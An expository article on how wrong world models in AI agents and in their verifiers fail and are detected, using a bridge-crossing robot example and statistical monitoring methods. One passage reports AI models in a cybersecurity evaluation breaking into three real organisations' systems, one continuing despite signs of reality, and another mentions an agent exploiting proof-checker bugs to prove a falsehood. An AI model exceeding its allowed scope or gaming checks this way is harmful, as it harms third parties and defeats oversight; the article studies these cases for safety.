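# Wrong world models in AI agents and in their verifiers: how each is detected and which is more dangerous

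## Two world models and two ways of being wrong

An AI agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Software that writes and runs code is an agent, and so is a robot that carries parcels. To choose well, an agent has to predict what each action will lead to, and whatever it uses to make those predictions is its world model. A verifier is another person or program that checks whether the agent's behavior is acceptable, before the agent starts work and often while it is working. It might be a human supervisor, a suite of software tests, or a program that checks mathematical proofs. The verifier also has to predict the results of the agent's actions, so it too relies on a model of the agent's surroundings.

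An agent with a wrong world model may do harm while pursuing exactly the goal its owner wanted. A verifier with a wrong world model may approve actions it should have stopped, even if its reasoning is flawless. Repairing one model leaves the other unchanged, and the two errors have quite different consequences. They are easy to confuse because both are mismatches between a description and the world, and sometimes the agent and verifier share one description.

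### The agent and its model

A delivery robot has to carry parcels across a river. It can use a narrow bridge, from which it sometimes falls, or a longer road, which is safe. At each step, the robot is in some state (on the near bank, with a parcel) and picks an action (bridge or road). The next state depends on both, and partly on chance. The true environment, $P^*$, is the set of real probabilities of these changes, where $P^*(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The true probability of falling from the bridge is 0.02 per crossing, but the robot and its owner may not know that.

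A policy is a rule that turns an agent's task and its observations so far into an action or into probabilities over actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term "world model" applied to everything from learned simulators to video generators, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The robot's model can therefore safely omit the colour of the railings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use the term more narrowly, for any approximation of the transition probabilities whose error has a known bound. The agent's model, $P_A$, consists of the transition probabilities on which the agent in fact acts, which need not be accurate.

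Some agents hold these probabilities explicitly, in a table or a neural network that takes a state and an action and predicts what follows, and they plan by running candidate actions through it. Many others have only a trained policy that goes straight from observation to action, with no component where an engineer could look up the chance of a fall. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could do without such internal representations. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved nearly the opposite for agents that pursue a wide enough set of multi-step goals. If such an agent's success rate stays within a fixed margin of the best possible, its choices alone determine an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. Their proof assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under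 Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it. Agents built on language models probably also hold their world models implicitly. Zhu points out that their training text is full of actions and consequences, so learning to predict the next word may also teach them something about how the world responds.

The bridge example shows how a choice implies a probability. Suppose the bridge saves the robot time worth 1 unit and a fall loses it 100 units. If the chance of a fall is $p$, taking the bridge is worth $1 - 100p$ more than taking the road, so the bridge is better when $p$ is below 0.01. A robot with these values that takes the bridge is acting as though $p$ were below 0.01, whether or not any part of it represents $p$. Under $P^*$, $p$ is 0.02, so the difference is $1 - 2 = -1$ and the road is better. If the robot's model instead gives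 $p = 0.001$, the difference is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ and the robot takes the bridge.

General competence does not prevent this mistake. The guarantee that Richens and colleagues prove is weak for rare events. When the true probability of a transition is small, the model implied by a capable agent's choices can misstate that probability by a large factor. So an agent may do very well at most of its tasks without having learned how often it falls.

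### The verifier and its model

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI-written software is checked, in terms that also fit other agents. An evaluator, such as a code review, a test suite or a machine-checked proof, judges whether a program meets a set of requirements, using a model of the environment where the program will run. This model may be written down or exist only in the evaluator's assumptions. For example, if a test replaces an outside service with a stand-in that ignores the service's limit on how often it can be called, the test relies on a wrong, unwritten model of that service. The verifier's model, $P_V$, is the description of the agent's environment, written or not, that the verifier uses to judge the agent's work.

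A certificate is a verifier's statement that an agent meets a requirement. Let the robot's owner require a chance of less than 10% of any fall in 100 crossings. If the crossings are independent of one another, that chance is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{100}.$$

With $p = 0.001$, the formula gives 9.5%, and the verifier approves the bridge. With the true value, 0.02, it gives 86.7%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so rechecking it would not reveal which result is wrong. The model also assumes independence, which would not hold if a fall loosened a plank. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the dependence on a model explicit: in its proposed architecture, a verifier proves that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a stated world model.

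There is no reason why $P_V$ should match $P_A$. A verifier needs a model simple enough to reason about, and a more realistic model is usually less simple. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) explains that a model that accounts for more of what the real system might do has more parameters and a larger scope, which makes it harder to verify anything about it. Models can differ even within one engineering project. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) warns that planning software, simulators, monitors and safety cases (the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) may each treat uncertainty or the limits of safe operation differently. A human verifier may not share the agent's concepts.

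### When a wrong model counts as a failure

Every model departs from the world somewhere, so a mismatch alone cannot be the test of failure. The usual measure of mismatch between two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In plain words, it measures how badly one distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. Each outcome $x$ contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its true probability and the probability that the model gave it, and the average runs over outcomes as often as they really occur:

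$$D(P^* \,\|\, P_A) = \sum_x P^*(x) \log \frac{P^*(x)}{P_A(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and infinite when the model gives probability zero to something that can happen. It is also asymmetric. With natural logarithms, the divergence for a single crossing is 0.041 when the true probability is 0.02 and the model's is 0.001, but 0.016 when the two are swapped.

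The measure does not account for how much depends on the prediction. A model that put the chance of a fall at 0.1 would score worse, with a divergence of 0.051, but it would correctly keep the robot on the road and would lead the verifier to refuse the bridge. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the general point that a learned account of the environment needs to be faithful enough for the decisions and actions that follow from it, and that prediction error alone does not show whether it is.

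The agent's model fails when its errors about actions change the agent's choice. With the same goal but $P^*$ in place of $P_A$, the agent would have chosen something better. The verifier's model fails when a certificate that is true under $P_V$ is false under $P^*$.

The same wrong number can be a failure in one model and harmless in the other, because the robot and the verifier have different thresholds. The robot crosses the bridge if its model puts the probability of a fall below 0.01. The verifier refuses if its model puts that probability above about 0.00105, where the chance of any fall in 100 crossings reaches 10%. Suppose the probability is 0.005 in both models but is actually 0.02. The robot values the bridge at 0.5 and crosses, so its model has failed. The verifier computes a 39% chance of a fall and refuses, so its equally wrong model has not failed. Now suppose the probability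 is 0.001 in both models but is actually 0.005. The robot would cross with or without the error, but the verifier wrongly approves, so only the verifier's model has failed.

### Thin data, noise and missing observations

A forecast can be bad for several reasons, and the remedies differ. To fit a model, a statistician usually picks a family of candidate distributions and uses the data to select one. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (2025) formally defines a model as misspecified if the distribution that generates the data lies outside the family. Suppose the bridge is dangerous mainly when wet. The chance of a fall is 0.001 on dry days and 0.096 on wet ones, and one day in five is wet, so the average is 0.02. If the family allows only a constant fall probability, none of its distributions matches this, and the model is misspecified.

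The robot can fit such a family to its data without any visible failure. The estimate settles on what *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls a pseudo-true value, which for the standard fitting method is the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Here that value is 0.02, which is correct on average but wrong on every day. With this estimate, the robot takes the road in dry weather, when the bridge would be worth 0.9 per crossing, and understates the danger nearly fivefold in wet weather. A million more crossings would make the estimate more precise but would not correct these errors.

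A badly estimated parameter is a less serious problem, because the model family contains the truth and there is just too little data. If the chance of a fall is 0.02 per crossing in all weather, the robot has a 36% chance of making its first 50 crossings without a fall. If that happens, an estimate from those crossings alone would be close to zero. More crossings will correct the estimate.

Noise is not a fault in the model. Even a robot with the exact probability of falling cannot predict which crossing will end in the river, and one fall does not refute a model that put the chance at 0.02 per crossing. But noise can also hide a wrong model. If the true chance is 0.02, there is a 13% chance that 100 crossings pass without a fall, and a certificate based on 0.001 would then look well founded.

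The remaining problem is missing observations. Zhu separates the transition probabilities from the probabilities of what the agent's sensors register in each state. If the robot has a correct model of the wet bridge and the dry bridge but cannot sense which one it faces, its best forecast for today is again 0.02, the same as the misspecified model's. A moisture sensor would help this robot, but not one whose model leaves out the weather.

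In writing on AI alignment, "misspecification" generally refers to something other than an error in a world model. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a designer's mistake in implementing the task specification. That is an error about what to aim for, and it can occur even with a perfect model of the world.

### Wrong goals, wrong requirements and faulty proofs

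Suppose a fall scores −100 for the owner, but the robot's designers gave it a goal that scores a fall at only −10. Even with a perfectly accurate model, the robot values crossing the bridge at $1 - 10 \times 0.02 = 0.8$ and crosses. The error is in the goal, so there is nothing in $P_A$ to correct.

A verifier can have the right model and still check for the wrong thing. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) imagines a program that must take a number $C$ and return two numbers whose product is $C$. A program that always returns 1 and $C$ provably meets this requirement, because the designer forgot to exclude 1. The owner's rule for the robot may have a similar gap. On a bridge where the true chance of a fall is 0.001 per crossing, a certificate for 100 crossings is true, but if the robot makes 1,000 crossings a year, the chance of a fall within the year is still 63%.

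In practice, wrong requirements and wrong models occur together. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI system that was asked to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves values and returns them on request. The resulting program increased throughput sixfold and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values. The test data were predictable, so the program regenerated them on demand. The requirements did not state that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. The test's model of those users was also wrong, because real data are not predictable. Better test data would have corrected the model, but the requirements would still have been incomplete.

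A verifier can also reason incorrectly from a correct model and a correct requirement. A careless verifier who knows the true figure of 0.02 might compare 2% with the 10% limit, forget the hundred crossings, and approve the bridge. Krentsel and colleagues call the software equivalent an evaluation gap. It usually means that the tests missed some case, and a sound formal proof closes the gap for a given model and requirements.

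Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, list four conditions that such a proof still depends on. The program that checks the proof must accept only valid proofs, the mathematical theory behind the proof must be consistent, the definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the model in the proof must match the deployed system. The proof establishes none of these conditions. An unsound checker or an inconsistent theory undermines the proof itself, while a poor definition of safety is a wrong requirement and a mismatch with the deployed system is a wrong $P_V$.

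Proofs themselves rarely go wrong by accident, to judge from CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the known bugs and finds none in the verified parts. The bugs were in the specification and in unverified components that the proof relies on, most of them in the code that writes out the final assembly instructions. That record covers only accidental errors, and a deliberate search can find others. Kang and Kim report that two releases of the proof checker Lean in 2026 fixed bugs that could let invalid proofs through, after OpenAI's models had helped to find them. An OpenAI agent used one of the bugs to prove a falsehood in two separate ways. Proof errors are probably still the least common of the errors described here, though the margin looks smaller than it did in 2022.

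### The bridge, case by case

The robot now submits its chosen route to the verifier, which approves or blocks it for the next 100 crossings. If the verifier blocks the bridge, the robot takes the road. The right model has 0.02 and the wrong one has 0.001.

| Agent's model | Verifier's model | A fall costs the agent 100 | A fall costs the agent 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Agent chooses the road; no falls | Agent chooses the bridge; verifier blocks it |
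| Wrong | Right | Agent chooses the bridge; verifier blocks it | Agent chooses the bridge; verifier blocks it |
| Right | Wrong | Agent chooses the road; no falls | Agent chooses the bridge; verifier approves; 86.7% chance of a fall |
| Wrong | Wrong | Agent chooses the bridge; verifier approves; 86.7% chance of a fall | Agent chooses the bridge; verifier approves; 86.7% chance of a fall |

A verifier with the right model keeps every robot off the bridge, whatever the robot's model and whatever penalty it assigns to a fall. A robot with the right model and the right goal requests the road, but the verifier would refuse it too if it requested the bridge.

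When the verifier is wrong, the outcome depends on the agent. A robot that has the right model and counts a fall as a loss of 100 still takes the road, and nobody discovers that the verifier would have approved the bridge. If the robot's model is also wrong, it crosses the bridge with the verifier's approval. Over 100 crossings, it saves time worth 100 but can expect two falls, a loss of 200. On average it therefore loses 100, although its model predicted a gain of 90.

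The robot that counts a fall as a loss of only 10 will cross the bridge whether its model is right or wrong. It values crossing at 0.99 with the wrong model and at 0.8 with the right one. By the definition above, its model can be wrong here without having failed. The robot crosses because its penalty for falling is low, and it would stay off the bridge only if it put the probability of a fall above 0.1. The verifier is the only protection against such an agent.

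These results depend partly on the numbers chosen. The owner's rule is about ten times stricter than the robot's own threshold when the penalty for a fall is 100, so a correct verifier will also block some bridges that are worth the risk by the robot's threshold. The wrong model also passes the test only narrowly. If the model's chance of a fall had been 0.0011 instead of 0.001, the verifier would have computed 10.4% and refused.

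Smith recounts that on 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen. The people who assessed the threat launched nothing. These human verifiers could correct the system because their model included facts that the system's model left out: the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and Khrushchev was in New York. Smith's point was that a formal proof of the program's correctness would not have helped, since there is no reason to think it would have revealed the problem with the moon.

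In 2026, AI agents and the people testing them had the same error in their world models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which the company and its testing partner believed that the test environment had no internet access, and the company's Claude models were told the same. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. According to this first report, they did so largely because they took those systems for part of the exercise. The two errors were not independent, because the testers' mistaken belief was written into the agents' instructions. If two world models are each wrong one time in ten, both are wrong one time in a hundred when their errors are independent, but one time in ten when the errors come from a single source. Krentsel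 and colleagues make a related argument that adding reviewers who work from the same documents adds people liable to the same oversights.

In September 2026 Anthropic revised its account. Its researchers had restarted the models from points within the original transcripts and changed the evidence to see whether the models would act differently. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that it was not in one made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

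Opus 4.7 behaved somewhat like the robot with a penalty of 100 for a fall, which changes its choice when someone corrects its model. Mythos 5 was closer to the robot with a penalty of 10, which keeps its choice after the correction from 0.001 to 0.02 and changes it only at a much higher figure. The comparison is loose, and Anthropic now regards what a model writes about its situation as poor evidence of what it believes. Still, the comparison suggests that the first report put too much of the blame on a false belief and too little on a readiness to do harm for the sake of the task.

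### When the models are too pessimistic

A model can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the bridge is sound, with a true chance of a fall of 0.0001 per crossing, but the wrong model puts the chance at 0.02. If the robot counts a fall as a loss of 100, the bridge is worth 0.99 per crossing, and the chance of any fall in 100 crossings is 1%, well within the owner's limit. A robot with the pessimistic model still takes the road, and a correct verifier doesn't object because the road is safe. A robot with the right model asks to use the bridge, but a pessimistic verifier refuses. Either way, the robot makes 100 needless detours, for a total loss of 99.

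For this robot, then, a fall on the dangerous bridge required both models to be wrong, whereas a detour round the sound bridge requires only one. Each further verifier with a veto makes an approved fall less likely and a needless detour more likely. (The robot to which a fall costs 10 is an exception. It asks for the sound bridge even with the pessimistic model, so only the verifier's error can hold it back.)

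By the definitions of failure, the pessimistic agent's model has failed because it changed the choice for the worse, but the pessimistic verifier's model has not, because the verifier only withheld a true certificate and issued no false one. Safety engineers often accept such detours on purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues, for instance, want world models to allow for more than will happen, where this is feasible. A detour does little harm when the robot delivers parcels, but if it carries blood to a hospital, the delay may do more harm than the falls that the owner wanted to prevent.

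## Statistical tests for a wrong model

The robot's owner cannot look up the true chance of a fall. The only evidence about $P^*$ is the record of past crossings, and the model usually came from that same record. A statistical test checks whether some feature of the record would be very unlikely if the model were right. It must allow for chance, and it covers only the features someone thought to check.

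### Learning when every candidate is wrong

A Bayesian learner starts with a weight on each candidate model. After each observation, it multiplies every weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to one. If one of the candidates is true, its weight normally approaches one as the data accumulate. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that if none is true, the weight in the simplest case settles on the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved a similar result for families of models too rich to describe with a fixed number of parameters.

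The updating rule explains why. If $w_n(1)$ and $w_n(2)$ are the weights of two candidates $P_1$ and $P_2$ after $n$ observations, then roughly

$$\log \frac{w_n(1)}{w_n(2)} \approx \log \frac{w_0(1)}{w_0(2)} + n\left[D(P^* \,\|\, P_2) - D(P^* \,\|\, P_1)\right].$$

Even a slightly smaller divergence therefore gives a candidate an advantage that compounds with every observation. Suppose the true chance of a fall is 0.02, but the robot considers only two values, 0.001 and 0.1, with equal initial weight. Their divergences from the truth are 0.041 and 0.051, so in the long run the weight moves to 0.001. After 10,000 crossings with the expected 200 falls, the odds in favour of 0.001 are about $10^{44}$ to one. But a chance of 0.001 implies only about 10 falls in that many crossings. The robot is almost certain of a value that its record rules out, because the updating rule compares the candidates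 only with each other.

Berk showed that beliefs may never settle, because the weight can keep shifting among several candidates. This happens, for example, when two candidates have exactly the same divergence from the truth. The logarithm of their odds then wanders like the winnings in a fair coin-tossing game, so the learner can be nearly sure of one candidate for a long time and later nearly sure of the other.

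Misspecification can also make a learner overconfident when its estimate is good. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) gives an example with a normal distribution whose variance the model fixes at the wrong value, which can make the stated confidence too high or too low by almost any amount. Suppose the robot estimates the average duration of a crossing and assumes a standard deviation of one minute, when the real figure is three. Its estimate converges on the true average, but its 95% interval is only a third as wide as it should be and contains that average just 49% of the time. More crossings narrow the interval but don't raise that percentage. If the real standard deviation were half a minute, the interval would be too wide and would contain the average more than 99.9% of the time.

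### Two measures of the same information

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, turned this discrepancy into a test. The standard way to fit a model is to choose the parameter value $\theta$ that gives the observed data the highest probability. Near that value, there are two ways to measure how much the data reveal about the parameter. One is the curvature of the log-probability at its peak, since a sharp peak pins the parameter down more tightly than a flat one. The other is how strongly the individual observations pull the estimate up or down. For $n$ observations $x_i$ and a model $f$ with one parameter, the two measures are

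$$A = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 \log f(x_i;\theta)}{\partial \theta^2}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial \log f(x_i;\theta)}{\partial \theta}\right)^2.$$

If the family contains the true distribution, $A$ and $B$ agree except for sampling error. To test this, the statistician fits the model, computes $A$ and $B$ at the fitted value, works out how far apart sampling error alone could put them, and rejects the model if the gap is larger. With several parameters, $A$ and $B$ are matrices, which is why this is called the "information matrix test". In the crossing-time example, $A$ is exactly 1 because the model fixes the variance at 1, while $B$ is the average squared deviation, about 9. A modest number of crossings would be enough to reject the model.

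Golden, Henley and colleagues (2016) point out in *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification* that a model can pass this test and still be wrong. An extreme example is a model that assumes a constant chance of a fall, fitted to the bridge that is dangerous in wet weather. If the statistician enters the crossings one by one, as falls and non-falls, $A$ and $B$ are always identical, whatever the weather, because the average of a yes-or-no outcome fixes its spread. The test then has no power to detect that the model omits the weather. If the statistician instead enters the number of falls per day, with 100 crossings a day, the test can detect the omission, because the daily counts vary far more than they would if the chance were constant, which makes $B$ about eight times as large as $A$.

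The test can also detect a wrong model when comparing predictions does not. Golden and colleagues generated data from a known formula with linear, squared and cubed terms, then fitted both that formula and a wrong one that lacked two of the terms and included an irrelevant variable. On a standard measure of misfit, the right model scored 9,295.69 and the wrong one 9,295.94. Their estimated scores on new data were 9,303.6 and 9,305.6. Neither difference was statistically significant, so predictive accuracy gave no good reason to prefer the right model. But $A$ and $B$ were very similar for the right model and quite different for the wrong one.

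White's test behaved erratically, possibly because it compared too many matrix entries at once, so for many years few people used it outside linear regression. Golden and colleagues tried newer versions, some of which reduce the comparison to one or two numbers, and these performed well in their larger simulated samples. When $A$ and $B$ differ, a partial repair is to calculate the margin of error with the "sandwich" estimator, which uses both measures and gives a valid interval around the best available approximation. This corrects the overconfidence without making the model any more accurate.

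In *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, a review of White's later book on the subject, Shalizi accepts that some statistician may once have written down a completely correct model of this kind, but thinks it would be stupid to assume that this is common. If he is right, a sensitive enough test with enough data will reject nearly every model, so the owner learns little from a rejection alone. It is more useful to know which features of the data the model gets wrong.

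### Simulating data from the fitted model

Posterior predictive checks address that question. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996) developed them as a Bayesian counterpart to the classical tests of fit in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*. Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks* describes the procedure: fit the model, simulate new data sets from the fitted parameters, and compare a statistic of the simulated data with the same statistic of the real data. Each simulation uses a parameter value drawn from the learner's updated weights, so the results reflect both chance and the remaining uncertainty about the parameter. The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulations with a more extreme statistic than the real data. A value close to 0 or 1 means that the model rarely reproduces that feature of the data.

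Suppose the owner has records of 100 days on the weather-dependent bridge, with 100 crossings a day. The constant-chance model, fitted to these records, puts the chance of a fall near 0.02. The model passes a check on the total number of falls, because the fitting procedure has already matched that total, but it fails a check on the worst day. In about nine out of ten simulations of the model, no day has more than seven falls, whereas the worst day in the real record will typically have around 15. The owner may then find the cause by looking for what the bad days had in common.

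So the result depends on the choice of statistic, and an owner who never looks at single days will never find the error. A subtler weakness is that the check uses the data twice, first to fit the model and then to judge it. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) explains that this pulls the p-values away from 0 and 1, so the checks tend to miss misspecified models. The total number of falls is the extreme case, because its p-value will be near one half even if the model is badly wrong in other ways.

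The obvious solution is to fit the model on part of the data and check it against the rest. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) develops this idea and compares it to how a learner starts from earlier conclusions when new data arrive. However, holding data back leaves less for fitting, and repeating the check with each data point held out in turn can take too much computation.

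Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, doesn't accept that the original check needs correcting. He argues that its p-value is simply the probability that replicated data will be more extreme than the observed data. For him the issue is whether one wants to reject models at a fixed error rate or to explore how they misfit, and he prefers to do the checks with graphs. That is a good answer for a statistician who is trying to improve a model, but it helps less when a program has to decide whether to stop the robot and nobody is looking at a graph.

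### Why good predictions are not enough

Held-out data from the same bridge in the same season can confirm only that the model predicts well under those conditions. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* illustrates this limit with a straight line fitted to plenty of data, all from one stretch of a quadratic curve. The line fits well on that stretch and badly elsewhere, and data from a different stretch would have produced a different line.

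Suppose a bridge sags by $x^2$ centimetres under a load of $x$ tens of kilograms, and the robot has carried loads of up to 10 kg. The best straight line through those data is $x - 1/6$, which accounts for 94% of the variation in sag. For a load of 30 kg, the line predicts a sag of 2.8 cm, but the bridge actually sags by 9 cm. If the robot had carried loads of 20 to 30 kg instead, the best line would have had a slope of 5 rather than 1. The linear model therefore has no single right answer for how much the bridge sags per extra 10 kg, although each data set gives a precise one. Steinhardt distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model with too little data fits the noise. Here, more data from loads of up to 10 kg would not improve the line's forecast at 30 kg.

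The problem gets worse when the model contains a hidden variable, a quantity that is not observed directly and that the learner has to infer. Steinhardt's example is a model that infers people's preferences from the drinks they buy. If people like cold drinks on warm days and the data leave out the temperature, the model may attribute the preference to something else that varies with temperature. It may also exaggerate how uncertain people's preferences are, or rate the drinks as more alike than people find them. The model can still predict purchases well despite these errors, so accurate predictions don't guarantee that its "preference" variable matches what people prefer.

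The same thing can happen on the bridge. If customers order more umbrellas when it rains, a model that omits the weather may treat umbrellas as the cause of falls. It will predict falls rather well on held-out data from the same months. But if the owner therefore refuses to carry umbrellas, the robot will fall as often as before. The model has learned what usually occurs together, but it is wrong about what an action would change, which is what a planner needs to know. Ordinary records may never reveal this error, particularly if the robot's own choices determine which data it collects.

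One reader replied to Steinhardt that a capable learner would consider curves other than a straight line and quickly find that a quadratic fits best. The reply is fair for the first example, since precise enough measurements of light loads would show the bend. It is weaker for the second, because no curve can recover the weather from data that do not include it. Steinhardt proposes judging a model by its predictions across many situations, including ones that an intervention would bring about. He admits it is unclear how to train a model to this standard, since nobody observes most of those situations.

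### Betting against a model

A robot in service keeps producing data, and its owner wants an alarm as soon as the evidence justifies one. Ordinary tests do not suit this purpose because their stated false-alarm rate holds only if the owner runs the test once, after a number of crossings fixed in advance. If the owner runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate after every crossing and stops at the first rejection, each crossing is another chance for a false alarm, and the overall rate can rise far above 5%.

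Sequential tests avoid this by treating evidence as winnings. An imaginary bettor starts with a stake of 1. Before each crossing, the bettor announces a payoff $e(x)$ for each possible outcome $x$, and after the crossing multiplies the whole stake by the payoff for what happened. The bet is fair if the bettor could not expect to gain from it were the model right:

$$\sum_x P(x)\, e(x) \le 1,$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to outcome $x$. After $t$ crossings the stake $W_t$ is the product of all the payoffs so far. If the model is right, no strategy can be expected to increase the stake. If it is wrong, a bettor who backs the outcomes that the model underrates can grow rich, and that growth is the evidence against the model.

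The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate that the owner will tolerate. For $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 20. Ville's inequality, from 1939, guarantees that under a correct model

$$\Pr\left(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

The guarantee covers the entire run, however long it lasts, so the owner can check the stake after every crossing. To see why, suppose the model is right but the stake has a more than 5% chance of reaching 20 at some point. A bettor who started with 1 and stopped on reaching 20 would then finish with more than $0.05 \times 20 = 1$ on average, which is impossible when every bet is fair.

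### How long the bridge takes to reveal itself

Suppose the model's probability of a fall is 0.001 and the bettor suspects it is 0.02. The bettor's best bet multiplies the stake by the bettor's probability of the actual outcome divided by the model's. A fall multiplies the stake by $0.02/0.001 = 20$, and a safe crossing multiplies it by $0.98/0.999$, or about 0.981. The bet is fair under the model's probabilities, because $0.001 \times 20 + 0.999 \times 0.981 = 1$.

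If the bettor is right, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by

$$0.02 \log 20 + 0.98 \log 0.981 \approx 0.041$$

per crossing. This is the KL divergence between the true chance and the model's, which here acquires a practical meaning: it is the speed at which evidence against the model can accumulate. To reach 20, the stake's logarithm must grow by $\log 20 \approx 3$, so an alarm should take about $3/0.041 \approx 73$ crossings on average, or about 1.5 falls.

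That estimate assumes the stake grows smoothly, but it jumps at each fall and shrinks in between. One fall is not quite enough to trigger the alarm unless it happens on the first crossing, so the alarm usually comes with the second. An exact calculation gives an average of about 110 crossings and 2.2 falls. The jumps also make false alarms rarer than the guarantee requires. If the chance of a fall really is 0.001, the probability that this monitor will ever raise an alarm is about 1.5%, well below the 5% the guarantee allows.

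These encouraging figures depend on a twentyfold error and a bettor who guessed its size. If the true chance of a fall per crossing is 0.002, only double the model's figure, the chance of at least one fall in 100 crossings is 18%. That exceeds the owner's 10% limit and invalidates the certificate. Even a bettor who knows the exact value would need about 7,700 crossings and about 15 falls to detect this error.

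A bad guess can prevent detection altogether. The bet that pays 20 for a fall gains in the long run only if the true chance of a fall is above about 0.0064. If the chance is 0.005, the model is wrong by a factor of five and the certificate is false, but the losses on safe crossings still outweigh the gains from falls. The false-alarm guarantee holds for any fair bet, even a useless one that pays 1 whatever happens, so it does not ensure that the monitor will detect a real error.

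The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a model is right. To support a claim that the chance of a fall is below 0.001 with 95% confidence, the owner needs about 3,000 crossings without a fall, since $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. At the same confidence, 100 crossings without a fall support only the claim that the chance is below 0.03. A dangerous bridge is detected sooner, but only after robots have fallen into the river. Because the alarm usually needs two falls, it is useful if a fall only loses a parcel, but not if the first fall is a catastrophe.

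The monitor described so far is also slow to detect when a safe bridge becomes unsafe. After 1,000 safe crossings, the stake has shrunk to about five billionths. If a plank then loosens and the chance of an unsafe crossing rises to 0.02, the stake needs about 540 crossings to reach 20, instead of the 73 it would need from its starting value. The e-detector remedies this by adapting the same bets to detect a change that may begin at any time.

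### Monitoring a prediction score

Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, designed a monitor for the models on which formal proofs rely. ("Alignment" in their title means agreement between model and system, not the alignment of an AI's goals.) At each step, the monitor scores the model's predicted probabilities for the next state after observing that state. One of their two scoring rules is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for the worst. The monitor reports the average score with a confidence interval. With a chosen probability, all the intervals from the first step onwards contain the true expected average.

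The method requires almost no assumptions about the environment, which may change over time or depend on its whole history. It also takes little memory and compute, since the monitor stores three running numbers and a step took about 260 microseconds on a laptop processor even with a million possible next states. But the interval describes only the model's performance so far and is no guarantee of its performance on the next step.

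A low average score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. On the bridge where the true chance of a fall is 0.02, the model that says 0.001 has an expected Brier score of 0.0399, and a perfect model has 0.0392. Both look excellent on a scale from 0 to 2, because falls are rare and any model that predicts few of them is nearly always close. It is more informative to compare the model's score with the 0.002 it would earn if it were right. By the published formula, with a 5% error probability, the interval would typically need about 2,000 crossings and 40 falls to exclude that value. The betting monitor above needed about 110 crossings, though its bettor knew what to look for. Henzinger and colleagues recognise that a single score needs a reference point, and they also built a version that compares two models.

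Another of their extensions gives more weight to the predictions that matter for safety. In a small example, the model contains a group of safe states that the system never leaves once it enters, and the model's probability of staying safe forever is 0.9. The real system makes two kinds of move that are impossible in the model. One is harmless because it leads to another safe state. The other leads out of the group, which reduces the true probability of staying safe forever to zero. With extra weight on exits from the group, the monitor distinguished the model from the real system sooner than the unweighted version did. In a second example, the model was wrong only about states that did not affect the property of interest, and the weighted monitor correctly detected no problem. But a person had to choose the weights, and Henzinger and colleagues say they have no principled method for deriving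 them from a safety requirement.

### Betting on where the error lies

A model learned from limited data is almost certainly slightly wrong, so an alarm that sounds for any error is uninformative. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) therefore monitor robust models, which give a set of possible probabilities for each outcome instead of a single number. The alarm should sound only if the true probabilities lie outside the set. The false-alarm guarantee holds only if every bet is fair under every distribution in the set.

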